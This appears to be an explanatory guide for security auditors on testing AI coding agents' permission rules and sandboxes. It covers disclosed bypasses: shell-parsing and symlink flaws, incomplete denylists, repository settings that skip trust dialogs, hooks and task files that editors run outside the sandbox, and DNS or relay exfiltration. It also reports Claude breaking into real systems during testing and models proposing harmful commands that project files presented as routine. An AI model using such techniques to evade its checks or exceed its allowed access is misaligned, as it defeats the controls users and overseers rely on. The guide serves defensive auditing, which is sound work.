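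HackerOne's definition of good faith requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and IBM's also requires them to avoid harm to IBM. A company could try to use wording like IBM's to treat an embarrassing report as harm. HackerOne recommends that organisations not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not withdraw protection afterwards.

These texts are fairly new to AI. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. HackerOne (2026) launched its AI text the following January, and adoption is voluntary.

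Auditors probably shouldn't ask permission for work that doesn't need it, such as running the installed tool on their own machines, because asking invites the vendor to set conditions. For anything that involves the vendor's servers, a written agreement should name the accounts, dates and systems, state whether an AI agent may run the tests, and give both sides an emergency contact. It should also exempt the test accounts from suspension, because a promise not to sue doesn't prevent an automated ban.

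New state AI laws could make testing harder even if they don't mention auditors. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills in seven states. Four are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They regulate large developers and create no offence for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised research that uses a leading model.

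A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", with no exception for authorised tests. It covers only disasters with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, which no audit comes near. But Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protections for security researchers, expects developers to reduce the risk by restricting what their models will help with, which would also affect small, lawful tests. Disclose.io labels this an inference and acknowledges that AI companies refused such requests before anyone drafted bills like this one.

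Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. Under this definition, an authorised test is not a cyberattack, although a developer may still refuse to help with it. In a permission audit, such a refusal can lead to a false pass because the harness's permission check is never applied to the command.

### Cathedral and the edge of permission

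In October 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's bug bounty programme showed that a security test can find a real flaw while possibly breaking the rules. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, sells AI security tools to government and business. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents reached those systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

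*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of both sides and relays reporting by *The Washington Post*. According to a draft of Cathedral's report, its researchers worked under the bounty programme and used flaws in commercial software, which Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales, to reach meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models. Cathedral presented the result as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations. It said it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

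Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the outside tools. The researchers could reach some customers' business contact details and basic account records, but not their conversations with Claude, the model weights or the code of Anthropic's AI systems. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems.

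Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have handled it better. His assessment supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw, but does not settle whether Cathedral had permission to find it in this way.

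Anthropic can permit attacks on its own systems, but it cannot waive the rights of a supplier whose software it rents. A bounty programme's scope may exclude that supplier's systems even when an attack through them would reach the data of the company running the programme. HackerOne states that adopting a safe harbour does not change a programme's scope, and GitHub seeks a separate commitment from an affected third party before passing on a researcher's findings. Cathedral's best argument is that real attackers do not stop at such boundaries, so a test that does may miss the easiest way in. This is a good reason to ask for a wider scope, but it does not justify assuming permission.

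The same limit applies to permission audits whenever an agent has access to other services. If a researcher finds that Claude Code will post to a project tracker without approval, they can demonstrate this on a tracker account created for the test. Using the same method to view a real company's projects would add little evidence and would require consent from that company and perhaps from the tracker's operator. If a test unexpectedly exposes a stranger's data, the safest course is to stop, keep no copy beyond what proves the access, and report exactly what happened.

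### A machine to throw away

A good test setup gives the agent access only to things the auditor owns and makes every forbidden effect visible. The auditor runs the agent in a virtual machine and restores that machine from a saved copy before each run. A container is usually a worse choice because it shares the host's operating system kernel and may lack features that the agent's own sandbox needs. The auditor also turns off shared folders, the shared clipboard and login key forwarding, since an agent could use them to reach data and systems outside the test.

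The auditor should use a separate subscription to the agent, with a spending limit, and separate accounts on any code host or mail service the agent will use. These accounts should exist only for the test, so that a suspension doesn't lock the auditor out of an account they use for work. Any messages the agent sends should go only to the auditor's own accounts.

The machine should contain no real passwords or keys. The auditor instead uses dummy secrets, which are made-up strings in the right format that don't give access to anything. Each one is unique and stored in only one file, so if it turns up in outgoing traffic, the auditor knows which file it came from.

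Forbidden reads are harder to detect than forbidden writes, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged. A distinctive phrase in a marker file may reappear in the agent's transcript, but a program can also read the file and reveal nothing, or encode the text before sending it. The auditor should therefore have the operating system log every attempt to open the marker files, including failed attempts, which show that a request reached the file but was refused.

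The network needs the most care. Most agents must reach the vendor's model, so the auditor allows that connection and blocks all others. The auditor then sets up stand-ins, on a server inside the closed network, for anything else the agent might try to contact, such as a package library or a website with hostile instructions. The stand-ins also help the auditor avoid wrongly passing the agent's own sandbox. If the outer firewall blocks a forbidden upload, the auditor cannot tell whether the sandbox would have blocked it. An upload that reaches a stand-in proves that the sandbox let it through.

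If the product accepts a different model address, the auditor can replace the model with a small program that returns prepared proposals. The model's refusals then can't disrupt the tests, and the auditor can close the outside connection completely. An automatic approver on the vendor's servers can't be tested this way because it still needs the real service. The auditor should also disconnect any tools that run on the vendor's servers and aren't required for the test, because their traffic never passes through the local firewall.

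The firewall should run outside the virtual machine, where the agent cannot change it. Before each series of tests, the auditor should try to connect from inside the machine to a harmless external server they control, by name and by IP address, over every network protocol the machine supports. Every attempt should fail and appear in the firewall's log. A network diagram, or a line in the instructions telling the agent that it is isolated, cannot replace this check.

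The check matters more when an agent also runs the tests. It could have prevented Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which CBS News reported in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). A human tester who came across a real company's login page would probably stop and ask, but an agent that believes it is in a closed exercise may treat the page as the next target and break in within minutes, perhaps while the auditor is asleep. A limit on running time and an alert on any blocked connection reduce the danger further.

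To make a run repeatable, the auditor should keep the installer and its checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), the saved machine, the settings files, and copies of the packages and tool servers that the test uses, as well as pinning the agent's version. The record of each run should also include the date, the time and the model's exact name.

An auditor can answer most questions about a test with four logs that share a common clock: the agent's transcript, the harness's decisions where the product exposes them, the operating system's record of programs and files, and the firewall's record of traffic. When an action doesn't happen, the auditor can use these logs to tell whether the model never proposed it, a rule stopped it or the sandbox stopped it. The auditor should store the logs outside the test machine so that the agent cannot alter them if the sandbox breaks. The auditor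 can also use them to give the vendor a complete list of what the agents touched, which Anthropic says it did not get from Cathedral.

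## Testing the rules that allow, ask or deny

Once the test machine is ready, the auditor can start with the code that applies the allow, ask and deny rules, called the rule matcher. It is a good place to start because it should always give the same decision for the same text and settings. The auditor writes two small marker programs that only record their own name and the arguments they received, then sets a rule to allow one and a rule to deny the other. Any log entry from the denied program is a failure. The auditor can run thousands of harmless cases by using prepared proposals instead of ones from the model.

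### From a line of text to a decision

The matcher first parses the command into program names and arguments, and it should divide the text exactly as the shell will. To check this, the auditor proposes marker commands with unusual spacing, quotation marks and line breaks, and compares the harness's decisions with what the marker programs recorded. The results may differ between shells. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in the VS Code editor, warns that the product parses zsh and fish commands with the grammar of another shell, Bash, and can miss differences in syntax.

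The matcher also has to split lines that join several commands, and it should block the whole line if any part is denied. The auditor joins the two marker programs with each separator the shell recognises, then puts the denied one inside a loop, inside another command, and after a program designed to start other programs. Anthropic says that Claude Code applies deny and ask rules to nested commands, but when one program starts another, it checks the second only if the first is on a fixed list.

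OpenAI is more cautious about splitting. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits only scripts made of plain words and simple separators, and matches anything more complex as one call to the shell. A rule allowing a program therefore can't approve a complex script that contains it, but a rule forbidding the program won't block the script either, so a prompt or the sandbox has to stop it. OpenAI also provides a command that reports which decision a set of rules would produce, without running anything. An auditor can use it to test many cases quickly, but should repeat a sample in the running product.

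Deny rules can also block too much. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 refusals during seven weeks of research with a coding agent. In 54 of them, the harness refused a whole chain of commands because a single command in it matched a rule. Auditors should report such refusals too, because frustrated users may loosen the rules.

To apply rules about files, the matcher must also work out where each path leads. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes CVE-2025-59829, a failure at this step. If a user denied Claude Code access to a file, the agent could still reach it through a symbolic link, because the deny check ignored links. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120, and the entry rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. The reverse gap, which affected deny rules whose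 own paths went through a link, stayed open for about another year.

Auditors should test symbolic links in both directions. In current versions of Claude Code, an allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the link's destination match, but a deny rule applies if either does. The auditor can check this by placing a marked file outside the workspace and a link to it inside. In a harder test, the auditor redirects the link after the approval but before the agent opens the file. Anthropic says its file tools recheck the location then.

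When several rules match, their precedence determines the result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) restates thirty design decisions as testable properties, one of which is that the harness decides refusals first. Joshi's own harness failed that check, as well as one that requires it to approve only commands it can read exactly. To test precedence, the auditor writes contradictory rules for one marker program, in both orders and in every settings file, and compares the results with the documentation.

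Auditors who claim that deny rules always take precedence have to specify which set-up they mean, because the documented behavior varies. In VS Code, setting a command to "false" makes the agent ask before running it but doesn't block it, and some sessions approve read-only commands before checking the rules. Zed's *tool permissions* describes built-in rules that no user setting can override. In Claude Code, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has centrally managed settings or the user has signed in with a business account.

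When the matcher can't parse a command, it should ask or refuse. Claude Code asks, as it does for any command longer than 10,000 characters. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft for its Copilot tools, requires a refusal when the parser finds no command name and no rule matches the full text. The auditor can test this with unbalanced quotation marks and very long lines, each containing the denied marker program. The draft also lists fifteen minimum tests, but GitHub derived the draft from its existing parser, so the tests may accept that parser's mistakes as correct.

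An "ask" rule is only safe if someone is there to answer. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode rejected every permission request when it ran unattended. In a November comparison of eight agents, *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) lists a later version of OpenCode as approving them automatically. An auditor should test unattended runs separately and repeat the test for each release.

### When the text is a poor guide to the effect

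A matcher can follow its rules correctly and still approve a harmful command, because it checks the command's text and the damage comes from what the shell does with that text. Before starting a program, the shell replaces variables with their values, removes quotation marks and runs any nested commands. The program then interprets its arguments in its own way. *Flowsh* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, because its effects depend on the circumstances in which it runs.

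Li measured the disagreement between agents' matchers and Bash by sending each test command to an agent's unmodified matcher and, separately, to Bash in an isolated container, where monitors recorded which programs started and which files changed. A case counted as a failure only if the matcher allowed the command and Bash produced a forbidden effect, which excluded strings that merely look dangerous. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI shared a parsing library with a defect that hid a second command from their rules. Qwen Code's matcher correctly marked a nested command as needing the user's approval, but an allow rule for the outer command then overrode that result.

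These flaws could also be triggered in the complete products. Li gave seven agents restrictive rules and had two models propose the test commands. Forbidden effects occurred in 32 of 33 trials with one model and 24 of 33 with the other. Li asked the models for the commands directly, so the trials show that the flaws are reachable but don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed. Li reported the new flaws privately on 22 November under a 90-day embargo and left the exact triggers out of the paper. Flaws like these are common. Li counted 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026, of which 113 concerned a single agent, OpenClaw.

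An earlier survey by the AI security firm Adversa started from the source code. Ben Simon (2026), in *GuardFall*, examined eleven popular open-source agents. For each one, Ben Simon found the code that checks shell commands, if there was any, and wrote a test program that called it directly. The cases covered five classes of error:

- quotation marks that the shell removes
- variables that it expands
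- commands nested inside others
- encoded text that a chain of programs decodes and passes to a shell
- ordinary programs that become destructive with certain options

When a test case got past the rules, Ben Simon ran the real product with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a substitute home folder, then checked whether a marker file had changed.

GuardFall is strong evidence against five matchers. Ben Simon concluded that ten of the eleven agents left an exploitable path to the shell, but this total combines different kinds of result. The matchers in Hermes, OpenCode and Goose failed badly, with all 16 cases getting past OpenCode's and 22 of 23 getting past Goose's. Cline and Roo Code, which divide text into words much as the shell does, did better. Cline let through 2 of 13 cases and Roo Code 4 of 18. Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no matcher by default and relied on the user's approval. OpenHands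 and SWE-agent ran commands in containers, which protected the computer until Ben Simon switched to a documented local mode.

The result also depends on the model proposing the harmful command and the harness running it without asking. The model often refused to propose the command when asked outright, but did so when a project file presented it as routine work. The survey left out closed-source products, though Ben Simon mentions a deny-rule flaw in Claude Code that came from a shortcut to save tokens.

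The eleventh agent, Continue, let none of 21 cases through without approval. It splits the text the way the shell does, applies the same checks to nested commands, and asks for approval when it finds variables or output sent to a program that can run it. A short list of commands stays blocked regardless of the user's settings. This design often prompts users about harmless commands, and Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the prompts. In that mode, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. Ben Simon recommends the design to other developers, but Continue's maintainers had archived the project by November.

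### Why denylists stay incomplete

GuardFall also tested Cline with deny rules alone, which block only the commands their author anticipated. Eight of the 13 cases got through, compared with two when Cline also had an allowlist.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how much denylist authors leave out. They collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, they assumed its author wanted to block that operation. They called the list incomplete for that operation if another command on the system could still perform it.

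To find those other commands, Chen and Lin built a pipeline called Shellsieve, which has three stages:

1. A language model receives a program's manual and proposes arguments with which that program alone might perform one of the seven operations.
2. Shellsieve runs the proposal in a sandbox on a freshly made marker file and checks the effect. After a read, a random token from the file must appear in the output, and after a deletion, the file must be gone.
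3. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and can revise its proposal, up to five times.

Shellsieve reports a gap only if the command that exploits it worked in the sandbox, so commands that the model invented can't inflate the count. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which most outside auditors could afford.

Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete. Popular projects sometimes did better, but in every popularity group at least 44.4% of lists were incomplete. Only 11 lists came from projects with a thousand or more stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), so the figures for that group are rough.

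Chen and Lin tested three explanations and found support for two. The first is that list authors may not know about some programs. For every operation except deletion, less widely installed programs were clearly more likely to be missing from the lists. The second is that list authors may leave out a program with several uses because the agent needs it for harmless work. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. The third explanation was that list authors miss programs whose abilities are hidden, but most of the gaps involved abilities that a short public help page already mentioned. These are statistical patterns, and Chen and Lin did not interview list authors about what they knew or intended.

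An author would need to add an average of 217 programs to a deny list to block file reading fully, 54 to block deletion and 3 to block permission changes. Fully blocking every operation that a list was already meant to block would take 180 additions on average and 603 in the worst case. All these programs come with a standard Linux system, and an agent that can't use them will struggle to do much work.

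The true numbers are probably higher, because the model can miss commands and the study left out network access. An attacker can also look for the gaps in advance, since projects often publish their denylists along with their code. Vendors leave gaps in their lists too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and it sends these programs to the classifier even if the user has allowed them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard utility that can start a shell, and reported this to Anthropic.

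### Allowlists and rules on effects

If someone writing an allowlist overlooks a program, the result is a prompt instead of a breach. Li ran the same 968 harmful commands under a strict allowlist and under a rule set that relied more on denials. The share that Gemini CLI's matcher allowed rose from 4.2% to 22.3%, and OpenCode's rose from 9.3% to 36.4%. Six of the eight matchers did worse with the second set, and none did better.

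An allowlist that names only programs may permit harmful commands, because a program that normally just displays files may be able to write a file or start another program when given certain arguments. Li tested 55 harmful uses of programs that the allowlist permitted. To measure the downside of strictness, Li also counted how many of 161 harmless read-only commands each matcher did not approve automatically. The last row shows ShellPlan, Li's own design.

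| Matcher | Harmful uses allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands not approved (of 161) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 |
| Cline | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 |
| Codex | 39 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 |
| Continue | 9 | 18 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 12 |

Cline's second figure comes from a looser setting than the others, so it isn't directly comparable. Mistral's developers had written special checks for 15 programs, but 20 harmful uses still got through. Continue allowed fewer harmful uses than Codex and held up fewer harmless commands, so strictness alone doesn't explain the differences.

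ShellPlan prevents the matcher and the shell from interpreting a command differently by not using a shell. It translates the command once into a plan, checks each program's arguments against a list of permitted forms, and runs that same plan. It admitted none of 4,174 harmful cases, although Li designed both the defence and the tests. Agents using it completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without any permission check. Forty of those tasks were designed to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and smaller models accounted for most of the loss. It also approved none of the 108 read-only steps in a set of recorded OpenHands sessions, because every command in them began by changing folder.

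Rules on effects avoid the need to predict what a command will do. For example, a rule can bar every program from writing outside the workspace. *Flowsh* monitors a running command and applies its policy according to the information the command has taken in. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, which holds file changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In one test, Claude ran a supposed optimiser, saw from the list of changes that the program had deleted one file and overwritten another, and restored the earlier state. Staging can't recall data that a command has already sent over the network.

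The most common rule on effects is an operating-system sandbox, but a rule on text can switch it off. With Codex's read-only sandbox on, none of Li's 55 harmful uses made a lasting change to a file. After Li added allow rules for the programs involved, 39 of the 55 qualified to run outside the sandbox, even though read-only mode was still on. Li classes this as a defect, but OpenAI defines an allow rule as permission to run a command outside the sandbox. The dispute is therefore about what users should be able to expect from read-only mode.

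### Rules that come with the code

Many agents read some of their settings from files in the project's repository. This lets a team share its rules, but it also lets a stranger who publishes code influence the permissions of anyone who downloads it. A repository can safely add restrictions, but it should never be able to switch off prompts, override the user's own deny rules, or suppress the dialog that asks whether the user trusts the folder. Any allow rules, access to extra folders, hooks or tool servers that it specifies should take effect only after the user accepts that dialog.

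Two public advisories describe flaws in which Claude Code broke this principle. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) explains that versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from the repository before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A hostile repository could prevent the dialog from appearing by selecting the mode that skips prompts. The entry rates this flaw 7.7 out of 10, far above the symbolic-link error. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a trust check that relied on an unverified file inside the repository. An attacker who guessed the path of a folder the user already trusted could use that file to skip the dialog and run hooks immediately.

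Ben Simon found a similar problem in Aider. A configuration file in the repository could turn on automatic testing and set the test command, which ran after the user accepted the first edit.

Claude Code now applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but waits until the user trusts the project before applying its allow rules and extra folders. Codex loads a project's rules only after the user trusts its configuration. Unattended runs are harder to protect because Claude Code shows the trust dialog only in interactive sessions. Anthropic also warns that a repository's settings take precedence over the user's, so a repository can turn hooks back on after the user has disabled them in their own settings file. Users have to disable hooks again for each unattended run.

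The auditor builds a test repository in which each setting that could widen the agent's powers triggers a different marker program. The auditor opens one copy and declines to trust it, opens a fresh copy inside an already trusted folder, and runs a third copy unattended. No marker program should run in the first copy. For the other two, the auditor compares the markers that ran with what the vendor's documentation says an untrusted repository may do.

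## Testing the sandbox

A sandbox should limit the damage even when the rules allow a command they should have blocked, so the auditor tests it by assuming that the agent can run any command. The tests depend on the kind of sandbox, because each kind restricts different things.

### The main kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ most in whether the agent's commands share a kernel with the rest of the computer. The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. If the commands share it, a gap in the sandbox's policy or a bug in the kernel can expose everything on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who controls everything inside must still escape to the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine.

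| Kind | What it restricts | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, network, system services and program launches, according to a written profile | Shares the kernel; only as good as the profile |
| Landlock (Linux) | Which files a program and its children can use, and some network connections | Shares the kernel; doesn't cover every kind of traffic |
| seccomp (Linux) | Which requests a program can make to the kernel | Can't tell one file from another by name, so it needs a partner |
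| bubblewrap (Linux) | Which files, processes and network links a program can see | Shares the kernel; exposes every folder the harness adds to the view |
| Container | The same, with its own set of system files and limits on memory and processor time | Shares the kernel; extra privileges can undo it |
| Virtual machine | Everything except the devices, folders and network links that the host provides | Shared folders and links; bugs in the host |

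Products often combine several of these. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, says the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all depend on the host's kernel. Prasakis ranks containers below microVMs, which are small virtual machines with a stripped-down kernel, but does not rank Seatbelt against microVMs because which is safer depends on the attacker. A strict Seatbelt profile may well protect a user better than a virtual machine that shares the user's whole home folder.

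A sandbox profile can deny everything by default and list what it permits, or allow everything by default and list what it blocks. An allow-by-default profile is in effect a denylist of operating-system features, and it has the same weakness as a denylist of commands. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, calls the allow-by-default profile in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, more of a suggestion than a restriction. A missing entry is also easier to notice in a deny-by-default profile, because a harmless task stops working and the user complains.

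One product can mix both defaults, so the auditor should record the default for each of reading, writing, starting programs and using the network. The cloud company Vercel, for example, runs agents' code in microVMs, but its default network policy gives that code unrestricted access to the public internet.

### The policy in force and what the agent can write

The auditor first reads the effective policy, meaning the limits on a running command after the harness merges its defaults with the user's and the project's settings. These limits can differ from those the settings file appears to set. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) includes among known failures an empty list of permitted sites that allows traffic to every site. The auditor should therefore try each setting with an empty list, a missing list and a misspelled entry. It is also worth removing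 a component that the sandbox needs, to see whether the harness then refuses to run commands or runs them unprotected.

The policy restricts only the actions that are checked against it. CyberScoop reported an earlier flaw in Antigravity that let one built-in tool skip the check applied by the strict Secure Mode. An attacker could therefore run code even when a cautious user had turned that mode on. Pillar Security, an AI security firm, reported the flaw to Google on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. To find such gaps, the auditor makes the same harmless request through every tool the agent has and compares the results.

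Next, the auditor lists every place the agent can write to. A small program inside the sandbox tries to create a marker file in every folder on the test machine and to change a prepared file in each, since permission to create and permission to modify can differ. If a write outside the permitted folders succeeds, the sandbox has failed. Action1's *CVE-2026-50548* describes two such flaws in the code editor Cursor before version 3.0, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Both let a malicious agent write files outside the workspace with the user's privileges.

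If every forbidden write fails, the auditor still needs the list of permitted ones, because some of those files can cause harm later.

### Files that other programs trust

Besides source code, a project folder contains settings that determine how an editor builds the project, which programs it starts and what it does when a task ends. The editor usually runs outside the agent's sandbox, with all the user's privileges. In the write-then-trust problem, the agent writes a setting that names a program, and the editor later runs that program without asking the user, so the agent has in effect run code outside the sandbox.

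*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) shows how common such escapes are. The three Pillar researchers published seven findings on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity in July 2026, and sorted them into four failure modes.

| Tool | What went wrong | Failure mode | Vendor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | An allow-by-default profile left open system features that could run code outside the sandbox | Incomplete denylist | Google accepted it as valid but lowered its severity |
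| Antigravity | The agent wrote a task file that the editor later ran | Settings that act as code | The same |
| Cursor | The agent changed a program in the project's Python environment, and an editor extension ran it | Settings that act as code | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | The sandbox's rules missed Git settings kept in an unusual place, and the editor acted on them | Settings that act as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
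| Cursor | The agent wrote hook settings, and the editor ran the hooks | Settings that act as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0, with an advisory |
| Codex | A list approved a command by name, although some of its options have harmful side effects | "Safe" commands | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could pass work to a privileged service on the same computer | Local services | Fixed, with an advisory |

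In most of these cases the operating system enforced the sandbox's policy correctly. The agent wrote files inside the workspace, as the policy allowed, and a program outside the sandbox then acted on those files. In the local service case, the policy let the agent connect to the service, which then performed actions the agent could not perform itself. The Codex command ran because it was on a list of commands deemed safe. Cursor had tried to protect its Git settings, but its rule covered too few locations. Only the first Antigravity finding concerned the basic design of a sandbox profile, and even there the kernel applied the profile as written.

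An audit can therefore pass a product that has this problem. The workspace claim set out earlier covers shell commands and the programs they start, but here the editor starts the program, perhaps an hour later. An auditor who compares the disk as soon as the agent's command ends will find nothing. The claim also needs to forbid programs outside the sandbox from running, without the user's approval, anything the agent wrote.

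To test for that effect, the auditor lets the agent finish, then opens the project in an editor, switches to another version of the code, closes the session and restarts the machine, as a programmer would. Meanwhile, the operating system logs which programs outside the sandbox open files on the writable list. For each file that can specify a program to run, the auditor substitutes a harmless marker program and repeats the routine. The results depend on the editor and its extensions, so the report should name them. An audit on a machine with no editor installed would miss most of Pillar's findings.

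Cursor's hook flaw shows that an attack may require little action from the user. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that the editor could run hooks when the agent's turn ended, without dedicated approval. The hook settings could come from a malicious project or from the agent itself. Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10.

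Vendors can repair such flaws by stopping the agent from writing the dangerous file or by changing the program that reads it. The first repair is quicker, but it creates another denylist, this time of files, and Cursor's history suggests that such a list is hard to complete. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an entry in another public database, records a Cursor sandbox escape through Git hooks in February, five months before Pillar published a different problem with Git settings in the same editor. Cohen and colleagues recommend that vendors run such helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible, and ask the user before the agent changes any file that can start a program. They also want products to record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file.

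Google's response was the least favourable of the three vendors'. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google left both Antigravity findings unpatched after judging them hard to exploit (a later section covers such disputes). The attack requires a developer to trust a repository containing hidden instructions, which The Next Web points out is an everyday risk for people who use these tools.

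Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". Coding agents exist to write files that other programs will run, so by this standard no useful one could be sandboxed. Code that a programmer chooses to run, perhaps after reading it, also differs from a settings file that an editor applies without notice. And a sandbox that keeps the agent away from passwords still helps until an outside program runs the agent's files. Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers of files from agents to other programs, which may explain the emphasis, but the fixes and advisories support the findings.

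### Services on the same computer

Programmers' computers run many background services, such as databases, build tools and the Docker service that manages containers. Some have more privileges than the user's ordinary programs, and some accept requests from any program on the machine. An agent that can reach one of these services can ask it to do something the sandbox forbids the agent to do. Pillar found this weakness in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

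The auditor lists the services from outside the sandbox and then tries to contact each one from inside. When a connection succeeds, the auditor has to establish what the service will do for a program that connects to it, and in particular whether it can read or write the user's files or start programs. The connection alone does not count as a failure of the sandbox, since a database with test data may be harmless. The fresh virtual machine recommended earlier has few services for the agent to reach, so its results can be misleading. Before this test, the auditor should install the services that programmers commonly use.

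Services running inside a sandbox can also put the host at risk. SideKernel, Prasakis's own sandbox, automatically makes any network service that starts inside it available on the host, so that a programmer can open a test website without extra steps. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service to the host, but accepts the risk for convenience.

### Where data can still leave

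An agent can do harm without escaping from a sandbox if it can send out what it reads there. Tuttle makes this point in an article about the design of Vercel's own product, Vercel Sandbox, and says isolation also needs egress control, meaning limits on outgoing traffic. Vercel applies these limits in a firewall on the host, where code inside the microVM can't change them even if it has full administrator rights in the microVM.

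The auditor begins by repeating the earlier firewall check from inside the agent's sandbox, this time against a stand-in server that the agent is forbidden to reach. The attempts should include name lookups, the queries that translate a site's name into an address. Designers easily overlook these queries because they seem routine, but they can carry data. In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Hadad (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, found that data could leave Amazon's AgentCore sandbox for agents through name lookups, even in a mode meant to isolate the sandbox from the network.

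The permitted sites are harder to test. Many services share their servers with thousands of customers, and Vercel warns that its list of permitted domains controls the hostname requested, not which customer's site the request reaches. An attacker may also have an account on a permitted site. For example, if the policy permits a public code host, the attacker could instruct the agent to upload private files to their own project there. The auditor should ask who else could receive data through each permitted site.

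In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a network failure in Vercel Sandbox that is even harder to detect. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could make a permitted server contact a forbidden one and pass data to it. The sandbox never communicated directly with the forbidden server, so its traffic looked normal. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

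Two months earlier, Tuttle's article had listed the use of a trusted package service as a relay among the paths a sandbox must account for. Vercel evidently understood this kind of failure, but its own product still had an instance of it. An auditor can't rule it out by testing the sandbox alone, because part of the failure happens on someone else's server. It is more honest to claim only that the sandbox blocks direct connections to forbidden sites, and to list indirect connections as a remaining risk.

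Cutting off the network entirely would close these paths, but an agent often needs to install packages, fetch code or call a model. Tuttle suggests changing the limits as the work proceeds, for example by allowing access to a package library during setup and blocking that access before any generated code runs. An auditor of such a product should repeat the network tests after each change, since a connection opened under the looser policy might stay open under the stricter one.

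### Stronger isolation and its price

Virtual machines offer the strongest isolation in common use, but they can fail too. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10, in the host's Linux kernel. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it through a public contest in which Vercel offered $1 million to researchers who attacked its sandbox.

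Yibelo read small pieces of the host's memory from inside Vercel's live service. He also crashed the host and took control of it on his own machines, which matched Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks. Most large cloud providers separate their customers with the same layer of Linux, so the flaw was not particular to Vercel.

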